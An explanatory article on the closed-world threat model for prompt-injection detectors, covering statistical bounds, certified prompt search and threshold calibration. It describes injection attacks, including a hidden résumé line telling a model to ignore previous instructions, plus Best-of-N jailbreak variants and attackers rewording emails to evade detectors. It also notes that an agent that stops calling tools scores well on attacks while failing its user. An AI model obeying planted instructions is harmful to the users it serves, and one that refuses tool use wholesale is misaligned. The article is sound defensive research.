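# The closed-world threat model in prompt-injection defence

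## What does the closed-world threat model assume?

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It works because applications built on language models usually combine their own instructions and the material they process into a single prompt, and the model may mistake a command in the material for one from the application.

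*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hiring manager who supplies an applicant's résumé to a model and asks whether the applicant has at least three years of experience with a certain programming library. The applicant has added a line to the résumé telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and print "yes". The applicant can hide this line from the manager by writing it in white on a white page, because the software that converts the PDF to text will still extract it. The manager's question is the target task, and printing "yes" is the injected task. The paper defines a prompt injection attack as a change to the data that makes the application carry out the injected task instead of the target task.

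An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in content that the model reads, like the résumé. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of such attacks, credits Perez and Ribeiro with the first systematic study of prompt injection and Greshake and colleagues with extending it to indirect injection. Indirect injection matters most for agents, language models that call tools, because an agent can send an email or change a password, while a plain chatbot can only print a wrong answer.

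Some defences try to make injected instructions ineffective, for instance by wrapping the data in delimiters or repeating the user's instruction after it. Others try to detect the injection. A detector is a classifier that labels an input as an injection or as benign; the application blocks whatever the detector flags and passes the rest to the model. The missed-attack rate is the share of attacks that the detector lets through. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. It can be lower than the missed-attack rate, because an email that gets past the detector does no harm if the model ignores the planted instruction. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if it evades the detector. They don't measure harm, which they say depends on the application and the model behind the detector. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026),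 in *RAISED*, a method for training agents to resist injections, instead check at the end of the episode whether the agent made an unintended tool call, disclosed something or took a harmful action. They also warn that an agent that stops calling tools will have a low attack success rate but fail its user.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can put any text into the data, cannot change the application's instructions and does not know which model the application uses. The closed-world threat model is slightly unusual because it describes how future attacks relate to those in a developer's test file, more than the powers of any one attacker.

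### 300 attacks and no misses

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that can read the user's inbox, summarise messages, draft replies, look up contacts and send mail. A detector checks every incoming message for injections before the assistant reads it. Before release, the developer collects 300 emails that contain injections and tests the detector on them, and it blocks them all. What can the company now truthfully tell its customers?

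Call the detector $d$ and keep it fixed: no retraining and no change of threshold after the test. For any attack $x$, let $m_d(x)$ be 1 if the detector misses it and 0 if the detector blocks it. The customers care about the attacks that will actually arrive. These follow some deployment distribution $P$, which gives each possible attack a probability, and the missed-attack rate in use is the average

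$$R_P(d)=\sum_x P(x)\,m_d(x).$$

Nobody can observe this number in advance. The developer observes the share of misses in the attack set, here 0 out of 300. Those attacks came from a source distribution $Q$, such as a public collection, a red team or last year's logs. If the 300 are a random sample from $Q$, ordinary statistical methods can estimate $R_Q(d)$, the missed-attack rate over the source. Estimating $R_P(d)$ also requires an assumption linking $Q$ to $P$, and the closed-world threat model makes the simplest one, $P=Q$.

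That equation combines two assumptions. *Representativeness* means that the attacks in the developer's source have the same distribution as the attacks people are sending. *Non-reaction* means that the deployment distribution does not depend on the defence, so attackers would send the same mixture of emails whether the company installed this detector, another one, or none. Formally, $P_d$ is the same for every defence $d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of attacks that arrive once $d$ is running.

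The test attacks can be unrepresentative even if attackers never react to the defence. Suppose every attacker copies a line from a web forum, pastes it into an email and never learns whether it worked. The developer's 300 attacks came from a collection of prompts that people typed straight into chatbots, but the real ones sit in newsletter footers and calendar invitations, surrounded by ordinary text. The perfect score was therefore measured on attacks that the assistant seldom meets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors under shifting attacks, describes how new attack styles appear and attacks move from standalone prompts into documents and tool outputs, while the detector keeps the threshold that its developer chose on a clean benchmark. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey, also lists among its limitations that published attacks may be a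 biased sample, since capable attackers may never disclose the ones that succeed.

Now suppose the company runs the assistant for a month without a detector, keeps every injected email that arrives, and draws the 300 at random from them. $Q$ then matches $P$ about as closely as possible. Next, the company switches the detector on. A sender who had been getting the assistant to forward contact lists notices that the lists have stopped coming and rewords the email until they start again. The attacks now follow $P_d$, which leans towards the emails that $d$ misses. *PIArena* (2026), an evaluation platform for prompt injection, is referring to this second failure when it warns that testing only on static, fixed-template attacks gives "a false sense of security".

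A wider or better-weighted collection of attacks helps with the first failure but does little for the second, because attackers develop the attacks that matter only after the defence exists. The company could collect a fresh sample after release to see how attackers currently respond to $d$, but they could then change their attacks again.

The closed-world model assumes only that emails in use come from the same distribution, $Q$, as the 300 sampled emails. The sample doesn't have to include every attack, and new emails can turn up in use as long as they appear as often as they would in further draws from $Q$. The distribution can also be as hostile as one likes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which derives bounds on the error of models that grade other models' outputs, illustrates this with a certificate computed on a dataset of jailbreak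 attempts, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training.

The requirement that conditions stay fixed is stronger than it sounds, because more than the attackers' behaviour can change. The certified distribution in that paper depends on the model that generates the text, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts it receives. A change to the generator, its decoding settings or the prompt mix requires a new computation on a labelled sample from the new distribution. The problem is milder for the email assistant. If the company replaces the language model that the detector protects, the missed-attack rate stays the same because the detector reads the same emails, but the attack success rate may well change.

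### An average over attacks, or the worst attack

$R_P(d)$ is an average. Someone worried about a determined attacker might want a different quantity, the worst case over the set $A$ of all emails that an attacker within the threat model could write:

$$W(d)=\max_{x\in A}\, m_d(x).$$

This equals 1 as soon as a single email exists that the detector misses, however rarely anyone would hit on it by chance.

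The gap between the two can be enormous. Suppose the detector misses one attack in 10,000 under $P$ because it fails to recognise a particular phrase. Most companies would be happy with that missed-attack rate of 0.01 per cent. A test on 300 random attacks would show no misses about 97 times in 100, so the developer will probably never discover the flaw. If one sender then finds the phrase and uses it in every email, the missed-attack rate for that sender is 100 per cent. The detector is the same and the developer's arithmetic was correct, but $P$ has changed.

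An attacker who can choose the distribution $P$ freely can put all of the probability on an email that gets through, so the largest value of $R_P(d)$ over all possible $P$ is $W(d)$. The assumption of non-reaction keeps the average from becoming the worst case. In the closed-world model, attackers choose their emails without regard to the detector, whereas in the worst case the attacker studies the detector before writing the email.

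The worst case is not necessarily the better number to report. Almost any detector built on a learned classifier will miss something, so $W(d)$ is 1 for nearly all of them and can't be used to separate good detectors from bad ones. The average can at least be used to rank them, and it seems the right measure against senders who mail one copied line to thousands of inboxes. Neither number quite suits a patient attacker with a particular target, because what matters then is how long the attacker takes to find a gap, and a test on a fixed attack set does not measure that.

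The average is taken over attacks, not emails, so a missed-attack rate of 1 per cent could mean one breach a year or fifty a day, depending on how many attacks arrive. It also weights every miss equally, whether the injected text is meant to produce a silly summary or to obtain the user's contact list.

### Where the name comes from

"Closed-world threat model" is not an established term in work on prompt injection, where authors tend to write about static attackers or independent and identically distributed samples. "Closed-world" comes from database theory. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) asked how a program should answer a question that its database does not settle. Standard logic leaves the question open, but under the closed-world assumption the program treats a basic fact as false if it cannot prove it. In Reiter's airline example, if no entry shows that Air Canada flight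 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the program concludes that it does not. This avoids the need to list every pair of cities that a flight does not connect, but Reiter noted that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented".

He thought this assumption was reasonable for most applications. An airline can make it because the airline decides which flights exist and records them all. No one controls or records all possible attacks in this way. Attackers invent new ones, and they have every reason to keep the developer's list out of date.

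Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson used the phrase "closed world" in the title of a 2010 paper, "Outside the Closed World: On Using Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection". Intrusion detection systems watch network traffic for signs of a break-in. Researchers had published many machine-learning designs for these systems, but few ran on real networks, even though machine learning was working well in product recommendation and character recognition. Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks is a different kind of task. A character recogniser is trained on many examples of every letter and classifies new ones by their similarity to those examples. An anomaly detector is trained on normal traffic and treats anything that looks different as suspect. This works only if the training examples cover every form of normal traffic, which is far too varied for that. Mistakes are also more serious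 in intrusion detection. A poor book recommendation annoys a customer, while a false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may compromise the network.

Their closed world differs slightly from the one in the email example, because they were chiefly concerned with systems that learn what is normal and infer the rest, whereas a prompt-injection detector usually trains on examples of both attacks and benign text. Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*, argue that having both labels does not make the world closed. In a closed-set test, every class in the test data also appears in the training data. A detector with only the labels "malicious" and "benign" looks closed in this sense, but a new kind of attack can still fall in a region where the training data support neither label, and the classifier will assign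 one anyway.

The experiment by Cruz and colleagues also shows how an average can hide the problem. They compared an ordinary classifier with one that can answer "unknown", using KDDCUP'99, an old set of network records in which some exploits occur only in the test portion. Familiar kinds of traffic dominated the test data, and the ordinary classifier scored slightly higher on closed-set accuracy, 91.1 per cent against 90.1. The one that can answer "unknown" overtook it once accuracy on unfamiliar kinds carried a weight of as little as 7 per cent. Cruz and colleagues say the dataset is too old to show much about modern networks, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but the averaging effect does not depend on them.

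The older usage still appears in work on prompt injection, but it has not been extended to injection itself. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) cover both intrusion detection and prompt injection in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, but they use "closed-world assumption" only for the intrusion detectors that Sommer and Paxson criticised. They define it as the failure of models trained on benchmark data to cope with the diversity of real traffic, which is close to what representativeness means here. The nearest term in work on injection itself is the opposite one, "open-world". The threat model of *CAITLYN* (2026), a system in which agents write their own defences against new attacks, has an "open-world operational environment", where adversaries can keep introducing new families of attack after deployment. An attack counts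 as "emerging" there if its structure, evasion methods and payloads all lie outside what the defence started with.

### How current papers state the assumption

Most authors who rely on part of the closed-world model say so, usually in a sentence or two of the threat-model section. Shire and Kim are among the clearest. They "adopt a static threat setting", in which the attacker "draws inputs from a fixed distribution over the six injection strategy types", gets no feedback from the detector and does not adapt. They exclude attackers who do adapt from their evaluation, so they assume non-reaction in full. They do not take representativeness for granted, and much of their benchmark tests it. Besides the usual held-out data, the benchmark has sets of obfuscated attacks and of inputs from other domains. Detectors with excellent scores on the held-out data do much worse on some of these sets.

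Dhouib and colleagues define the static attack more narrowly. Their adversary controls the output of one or more tools, such as an email or a search result, and inserts a string into it. The attack is static if that string is "chosen independently of the defended model", which they note is also how the benchmarks InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn work. On AgentDojo, their training reduced the attack success rate against one version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the 1.0 per cent is an average over injections written independently of the trained model, so it does not estimate the success rate of someone who has spent an afternoon probing that model. The definition also does not require injections to be realistic, so AgentDojo's may not resemble those that real attackers send.

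Sometimes the assumption is built into the notation. Liu and colleagues write an attack as a function of the original data, the injected instruction and the injected data, but not of the defence. An attacker who revised the wording after seeing a detector block it would need a fourth input, and none of the five attacks in their benchmark has one. They do note that a defence is more valuable if it holds against attackers who know more, so the omission looks like a deliberate choice of scope.

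A paper that offers a statistical guarantee has to state the assumption explicitly, because the proof uses it. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turn a general-purpose language model into a detector by searching for a good system prompt. They want to certify that its missed-attack rate stays below a level the user picks "on future samples from the deployment distribution". Under their Assumption 1, the labelled data for the certificate are independent draws from a distribution $\pi$, and the missed-attack rate they bound is also an average over attacks from $\pi$. The paper therefore uses $\pi$ for both the source and the deployment distribution. Because it does not define a separate $P$ and $Q$, a company that wanted to use such a certificate for its email assistant would have to compare the two distributions itself.

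## How does a count of missed attacks become a guarantee?

The email assistant's detector blocked all 300 test attacks, but it may still miss some in use. A detector that misses one attack in 200 would get a perfect score on 300 random attacks about 22 per cent of the time, while one that misses one in 20 would almost never do so. To set the standard guarantee, the developer rules out every missed-attack rate that would make such a good result very unlikely, and reports the highest rate left.

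### From a count to an upper bound

Suppose the developer draws $m$ attacks independently from the source distribution $Q$, and write $R$ for the detector's true missed-attack rate over that source, $R_Q(d)$. Each attack gets past the detector with probability $R$, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. The probability of $k$ misses or fewer is

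$$F_k(R)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}R^j(1-R)^{m-j}.$$

For a fixed $k$ below $m$, this probability falls as $R$ rises. After counting $k$ misses, the developer chooses a small failure level $\delta$, typically 0.05, and solves $F_k(u)=\delta$ for $u$. With $\delta=0.05$, if the true rate were above $u$, the test would produce $k$ or fewer misses less than 5 per cent of the time. This $u$ is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934.

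The bound $u$ fails if the true rate $R$ is greater than $u$. This happens only when the count is so low that, at rate $R$, a count that low or lower has probability below $\delta$. Let $k^*$ be the highest such count. The bound then fails only if the detector misses $k^*$ attacks or fewer, which has probability below $\delta$. This proof doesn't depend on how the detector works or what the attacks look like, and it holds for 10 attacks as well as for 10,000.

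With no misses, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^m=\delta$, so $u=1-\delta^{1/m}$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, recommend this formula for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. In their example, none of seven patients loses hearing, which supports the conclusion, with 90 per cent confidence, that the treatment causes hearing loss in fewer than 31 per cent of patients. They warn against inferring from this that the treatment is harmless.

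For the email detector, $u=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$, so the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses at most about 1.0 per cent of attacks from $Q$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for medical trials, the "rule of three", which produces nearly the same answer. If a sample of more than 30 contains no events, the 95 per cent upper limit on the event rate is about $3/m$. To claim a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent, the company would therefore need to test the detector on about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

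If another detector misses 5 attacks out of 500, the developer has to solve the equation numerically. The bound is about 2.1 per cent, roughly twice the observed rate of 1.0 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular detector is within its bound. If many companies tested their detectors in this way, at most about one in 20 would publish a bound below its detector's true miss rate.

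So far the guarantee concerns only $Q$. Extending it to the deployment distribution $P$ takes an extra line:

$$\Pr\big(R_Q(d)\le u\big)\ge 0.95 \qquad\text{(independent draws from } Q)$$

$$R_P(d)=R_Q(d) \qquad\text{(closed-world assumption)}$$

$$\Pr\big(R_P(d)\le u\big)\ge 0.95 \qquad\text{(the guarantee for customers)}$$

The middle line introduces the closed-world assumption, and the test results provide no evidence for it. If the defence missed none of 30,000 attacks from the same source, the bound would shrink to 0.01 per cent, but the company would have no more reason than before to think that $P$ equals $Q$.

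The first line needs care too, because test attacks are often not independent. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports no successful attacks in 400 evaluations spanning 55 attack types. If these were 400 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.75 per cent. But if attacks of the same type always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 55 trials, and the bound is about 5.3 per cent. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between. Without the defence, the systems also let through at most about 30 per cent of the attacks, so most of the 400 might have failed anyway.

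### Choosing the best of 20

Suppose the developer tested 20 versions of the detector on the same 300 attacks and released one that blocked them all. The 1.0 per cent bound would no longer hold. If every version had a true missed-attack rate of exactly 1 per cent, very slightly above the bound, each would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one got a perfect score would be about 63 per cent. If one did, the developer would release it with a false certificate.

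A Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the failure probability $\delta$ among the candidates. With 20 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the developer computes each bound at level $0.05/20=0.0025$. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, 0.05, so all 20 bounds hold together with 95 per cent confidence. The bound for 0 misses in 300 attacks rises to $1-0.0025^{1/300}$, or about 2.0 per cent. To get back to 1.0 per cent, the developer would need roughly 600 attacks without a miss. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so with 1,000 candidates it would still be only about 3.2 per cent.

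The correction doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent, which is useful because 20 versions of a detector will tend to miss the same attacks. But when errors overlap like this, the correction is stricter than necessary. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that models built with similar methods agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and uses this to tighten the standard bound.

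*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general method. For each candidate, the developer tests the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds a chosen limit $\alpha$, and certifies the candidate if the data reject the hypothesis. With a Bonferroni correction over $N$ candidates, rejection requires a p-value of at most $\delta/N$. For missed attacks, a valid p-value is $F_k(\alpha)$, the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were $\alpha$. This test is equivalent to checking that the Clopper–Pearson bound at level $\delta/N$ is at most $\alpha$. By the paper's theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified candidate has an error rate of at most $\alpha$. The developer can then choose among the certified candidates for any reason, even one found in the same data.

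They also describe a way to avoid the correction. The developer orders the candidates before seeing the results, tests them one by one at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first that fails to qualify. A false certificate is then possible only if the first bad candidate passes its test, which has probability at most $\delta$. This works well if the developer already has a good idea which candidates are safest.

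### Certifying a detector's prompt

Jawad and colleagues apply this recipe to the system prompts of their language-model detectors, which answer BLOCK or ALLOW. They assume that source and deployment data come from the same distribution. Conformal risk control would set a threshold on a score, but many hosted models return no probability with the answer, so the developer can adjust only the wording of the prompt.

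A prompt that blocks everything misses no attacks and is useless, so they also measure the benign pass rate $U(p)$, the share of benign inputs that a detector with prompt $p$ lets through. With $R(p)$ as its missed-attack rate, the aim is

$$\max_{p}\; U(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(p)\le\alpha.$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$. The sampling assumption applies to attacks and benign inputs separately, and each rate is an average within one class. The guarantee therefore still holds if the proportion of attacks to ordinary mail changes, but not if the kinds of attack change.

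Their simpler procedure is CPS, short for certified prompt search. It divides the data into a training set, a certification set and a test set, then works as follows:

1. Draw $N=20$ random samples from the training set and run GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, on each. This gives 20 candidate prompts before anyone looks at the certification set.
2. Count each prompt's misses on the certification attacks and compute its Clopper–Pearson bound at level $\delta_R/N$, where $\delta_R$ is the failure level for the missed-attack rate.
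3. Keep the prompts whose bound is at most $\alpha$.
4. Choose the one with the highest pass rate on the benign certification examples. If no prompt qualifies, return nothing.

Proposition 1 states what CPS guarantees. Let $\hat p$ be the chosen prompt, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of certified prompts, $b$ the number of benign certification examples and $\delta_U$ a failure level for the benign pass rate. With probability at least $1-\delta_R-\delta_U$,

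$$R(\hat p)\le\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad U(\hat p)\ge\max_{p\in\mathcal{C}}U(p)-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta_U)}{b}}.$$

The Bonferroni argument above proves the missed-attack part. The 20 prompts were fixed before certification, so all 20 bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta_R$. When they do, every certified prompt is within the limit.

The benign part of the proof can treat the benign examples as fresh data, because only the attacks determined which prompts were certified. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over independent examples is likely to be from its true value. When it is applied to all the certified prompts together, their measured pass rates are all likely to be within half of the square-root term of their true values. CPS might overestimate the pass rate of the prompt it chooses by that half and underestimate the best certified prompt's by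 the same amount, so the chosen prompt's true pass rate is at most the whole term below the best one's.

This second part is rather weak at the sample sizes in the experiments. With $\delta_U=0.10$, the term is about 12 percentage points for 897 benign examples and about 22 for 248. This part also compares the chosen prompt only with other certified prompts, all of which might block a lot of legitimate mail. Certifying no prompt at all also counts as a success for CPS under the proposition.

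The missed-attack part is much tighter, but it is hard to meet with a small certification set. Jawad and colleagues set $\delta_R=0.10$, so they test each of the 20 prompts at level 0.005. On their larger injection dataset, a prompt can miss roughly 67 of the 903 certification attacks, or 7.4 per cent, and still qualify at $\alpha=10$ per cent. On the smaller one, it can miss only 5 of 149, or 3.4 per cent. Even a prompt that missed none of those 149 attacks could not be certified at a limit below about 3.5 per cent.

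### When the search uses the certification results

CPS can only certify prompts it already has. If all 20 miss too many attacks, the developer will want to improve them and test again. The second procedure, CRISP, automates this. It starts with one prompt and, in each round, asks a language model for up to two rewrites. One revises the certified prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the training set and is meant to block fewer benign inputs. The other revises the uncertified prompt with the fewest misses on the training set and is meant to catch more attacks. Each request includes a few training examples that the old prompt got wrong. After 20 rounds, CRISP has at most 41 prompts.

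A Bonferroni correction for 41 candidates would not be enough, because the proof requires the candidates to be fixed before the test. In CRISP, earlier certification results determine which prompt gets rewritten next, so the later prompts depend on the certification attacks. Over many rounds, a search could find a prompt that performs unusually well on those particular attacks.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the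 training set. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, even though the analyst had used that set only to check which attributes to keep.

The safest remedy is to use new test data every time. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, call this sample splitting and note that the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds. CRISP has too few attacks for this. Splitting its 903 attacks among 41 prompts would leave 22 for each, and even a prompt that missed none of its 22 would have an upper bound of about 24 per cent on its miss rate, after correcting for 41 prompts at $\delta_R=0.10$.

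A reusable holdout instead restricts how much the search learns from each test. After $k$ yes-or-no replies, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of replies, so the search could submit at most $2^k$ different prompts next. One can then correct for all of these prompts, including those the search never reaches. Dwork and colleagues use this argument for one of their methods. The correction grows quickly with $k$ if every reply is equally likely to be yes or no, but much more slowly if nearly all the replies are the same.

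CRISP uses a version of this called Guess-and-Check, which Rogers and colleagues developed. For each new prompt it proceeds in up to three stages:

1. *Guess.* Compute an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training attacks. If it exceeds $\alpha$, refuse to certify the prompt and leave the certification attacks alone.
2. *Check.* Otherwise compute the bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, return the training bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
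3. *Round.* If the check fails, return a rounded version of the certification miss rate plus a safety margin, and record a failure. When no valid rounding remains, stop the search.

The failure level shrinks as the search goes on. After $i$ checks with $f$ failures, Guess-and-Check computes its bounds at level

$$\beta=\frac{\delta_R\,c_i\,c_f}{\nu},\qquad c_j=\frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2},$$

where $\nu$ is the number of ways in which the failures could have been arranged, multiplied by the number of possible rounded answers at each failure. The weights $c_j$ sum to 1 over all $j$, so there's no need to fix the number of checks in advance. With $\delta_R=0.10$ the first check uses a level of about 0.037. The twentieth, if none has failed, uses about 0.00009, which is far stricter than the 0.005 in CPS.

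Proposition 2 gives CRISP the same guarantee as CPS, except that the maximum number of prompts, 41, replaces $N$ in the square-root term. To prove it, Jawad and colleagues fix the training data and the randomness in the rewriting model, then imagine running the search for every possible sequence of check results. This produces a tree of prompts that is complete before anyone looks at the certification attacks, which only determine the search's path through it. Each prompt in the tree therefore has a valid Clopper–Pearson bound at its own level $\beta$. These levels sum to at most $\delta_R$ over the whole tree, so all the bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta_R$. Guess-and-Check never returns a value below a prompt's bound, so when they all hold, every certified prompt is within the limit.

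The benign half of the proof works because CRISP doesn't use the benign certification examples until its final choice. If it had used them to decide which prompts to rewrite, they would no longer be fresh.

### Results on four datasets

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on two prompt-injection datasets. BIPIA contains indirect injections, and Deepset contains 661 direct injections, jailbreaks and normal requests. They split each dataset into 20 per cent for training, 60 per cent for certification and 20 per cent for the final test. The judges, the models that decide whether to block, were gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini. The table gives percentages on the test set.

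| Judge | Dataset | Limit $\alpha$ | CPS: attacks missed / benign passed | CRISP: attacks missed / benign passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | BIPIA | 10 | 6 / 84 | 2 / 58 |
| gpt-4o-mini | BIPIA | 20 | 12 / 86 | 11 / 86 |
| gpt-4o-mini | BIPIA | 30 | 25 / 88 | 20 / 86 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Deepset | 10 | none certified | 2 / 83 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Deepset | 20 | 5 / 97 | 13 / 95 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Deepset | 30 | 16 / 96 | 11 / 96 |
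| gpt-5.4-mini | BIPIA | 10 | none certified | 1 / 78 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | BIPIA | 20 | none certified | 14 / 85 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | BIPIA | 30 | 17 / 86 | 18 / 89 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Deepset | 10 | none certified | 4 / 94 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Deepset | 20 | 9 / 99 | 5 / 99 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Deepset | 30 | 15 / 100 | 9 / 100 |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 settings, while CPS found none in four of them. The certified prompts improved substantially on the original, unoptimised prompt, which missed 60 per cent of BIPIA attacks with gpt-4o-mini and 38 per cent with gpt-5.4-mini.

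The strictest limit leads to the most blocked benign inputs. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt at $\alpha=10$ per cent blocked 42 per cent of benign inputs, while CPS satisfied the same limit and blocked only 16 per cent. With gpt-5.4-mini as the judge, CRISP's prompt blocked 22 per cent and the original prompt blocked 7 per cent. An email assistant that blocked a fifth of its user's legitimate messages would not stay in use for long, whatever its certificate guaranteed.

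The guess stage is probably partly responsible for the lower benign pass rate. CRISP can't certify a prompt unless the prompt's training bound is also within the limit, and the training sets are small. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, so at $\alpha=10$ per cent a prompt can miss at most one of them, even at the first and most lenient check. At that limit, CRISP's certified prompts missed 1 to 4 per cent of test attacks, well below the 10 per cent allowed. A less cautious procedure might have missed more attacks but achieved a higher benign pass rate.

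Most of CRISP's progress comes early. In a separate run on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini and a 20 per cent limit, one rewrite produced a certified prompt, but it passed only 50 per cent of benign test inputs. After 10 rounds the figure was 83 per cent, and another 30 rounds didn't change the chosen prompt.

The other two datasets test the judge on the model's outputs. In one it must detect responses that leak a confidential system prompt, and in the other, responses that disclose private information. Jawad and colleagues applied only the 30 per cent limit to these datasets, and both procedures met it. On system-prompt leakage, CPS missed 21 per cent of violations and passed 78 per cent of benign responses, while CRISP missed 8 per cent and passed 60 per cent. The two were closer on private information, where CPS missed 15 per cent and passed 97 per cent, and CRISP missed 22 per cent and passed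 96 per cent.

A certificate does not make a detector better than its uncertified competitors. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, missed 15 per cent of BIPIA attacks and passed 86 per cent of benign inputs. At the 20 per cent limit, CRISP with gpt-4o-mini missed 11 per cent of the attacks and also passed 86 per cent of benign inputs. The difference is about a dozen attacks out of 294 and could easily be due to chance. The developer could also compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for PIGuard on the same certification attacks, without any prompt search.

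A single split tests a certified prompt against its limit only once, so the paper repeats the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits with gpt-4o-mini. At a 20 per cent limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 met the limit on the test attacks. At 30 per cent, it succeeded in all 50. The guarantee required only a 90 per cent success rate, so the bounds look conservative. However, each split draws its certification and test attacks at random from the same pool, so the source and "deployment" distributions are equal by design. The experiment is a good check on the proofs and the code, but it can't show whether BIPIA resembles the attacks that users actually receive.

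### The Best-of-N test and the limits of the certificate

The paper includes one test outside the closed world, Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends up to $N$ variants of an attack and succeeds if the detector allows any of them. Jawad and colleagues took 30 attacks from the BIPIA test set and made variants of each by scrambling characters, adding harmless padding, burying the injection in the middle of a document and using similar tricks. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the prompt from MIPROv2, an optimiser with no limit on missed attacks, let through at least one variant for 80 per cent of the attacks by $N=40$. GEPA's prompt reached the same figure by $N=100$. CRISP's prompt at the 10 per cent limit stayed at or below 7 per cent up to $N=100$.

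This is encouraging, but CRISP's result means that no more than two of the 30 attacks got through, and two out of 30 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 20 per cent. The prompt also blocked 42 per cent of benign inputs on BIPIA, so some of its robustness may come simply from blocking so much. Finally, every detector faced the same variants, prepared without regard to how any detector responded, so the test covers an attacker who keeps trying but not one who learns from the responses.

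Jawad and colleagues present the test as a diagnostic and say that their guarantee does not cover repeated attempts or adaptive adversaries. They add that a shift in the mix of attacks, the user population or the judge model can invalidate a certificate. A change in the judge model is easy to overlook because the developer may not control it. If the provider of a hosted model replaces it with a new version, the same prompt may miss different attacks, and the developer has to certify the prompt again. Jawad and colleagues recommend using a certified prompt as one layer of defence and continuing to monitor for changes in the attacks.

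## How are guarantees set for detection thresholds and agents' tool calls?

Many detectors return a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which the email assistant blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more ordinary mail. The developer therefore wants the highest threshold that keeps the missed-attack rate within some limit, and conformal risk control is a simple rule for finding it.

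### A threshold from 999 attacks

Let $s(x)$ be the score of email $x$, and suppose the detector blocks every email that scores $t$ or more. The developer has $n$ calibration attacks that played no part in training. Write $k(t)$ for the number of them that score below $t$ and would get through. For a limit $\alpha$, the rule is to pick the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

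With 999 attacks and a limit of 5 per cent, $k(t)+1$ can be at most 50, so the threshold may miss at most 49 of them.

The added 1 matters much more in small samples. With 18 attacks, even a threshold that misses none gives $1/19$, or 5.3 per cent, so under a 5 per cent limit the developer can certify only a threshold that blocks every email. Certifying any other threshold takes at least 19 attacks. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, calibrated 23 language-model judges on instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, which included 35 injection goals. An even split leaves 17 or 18 of these for calibration, and at a 5 per cent limit every judge blocked everything. At 10 per cent, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of the injections but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate instructions.

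Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove a more general result. Each example $i$ has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ of at most $B$, where a higher $\lambda$ means a more cautious setting. The developer chooses

$$\hat\lambda=\inf\left\{\lambda:\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\le\alpha\right\},$$

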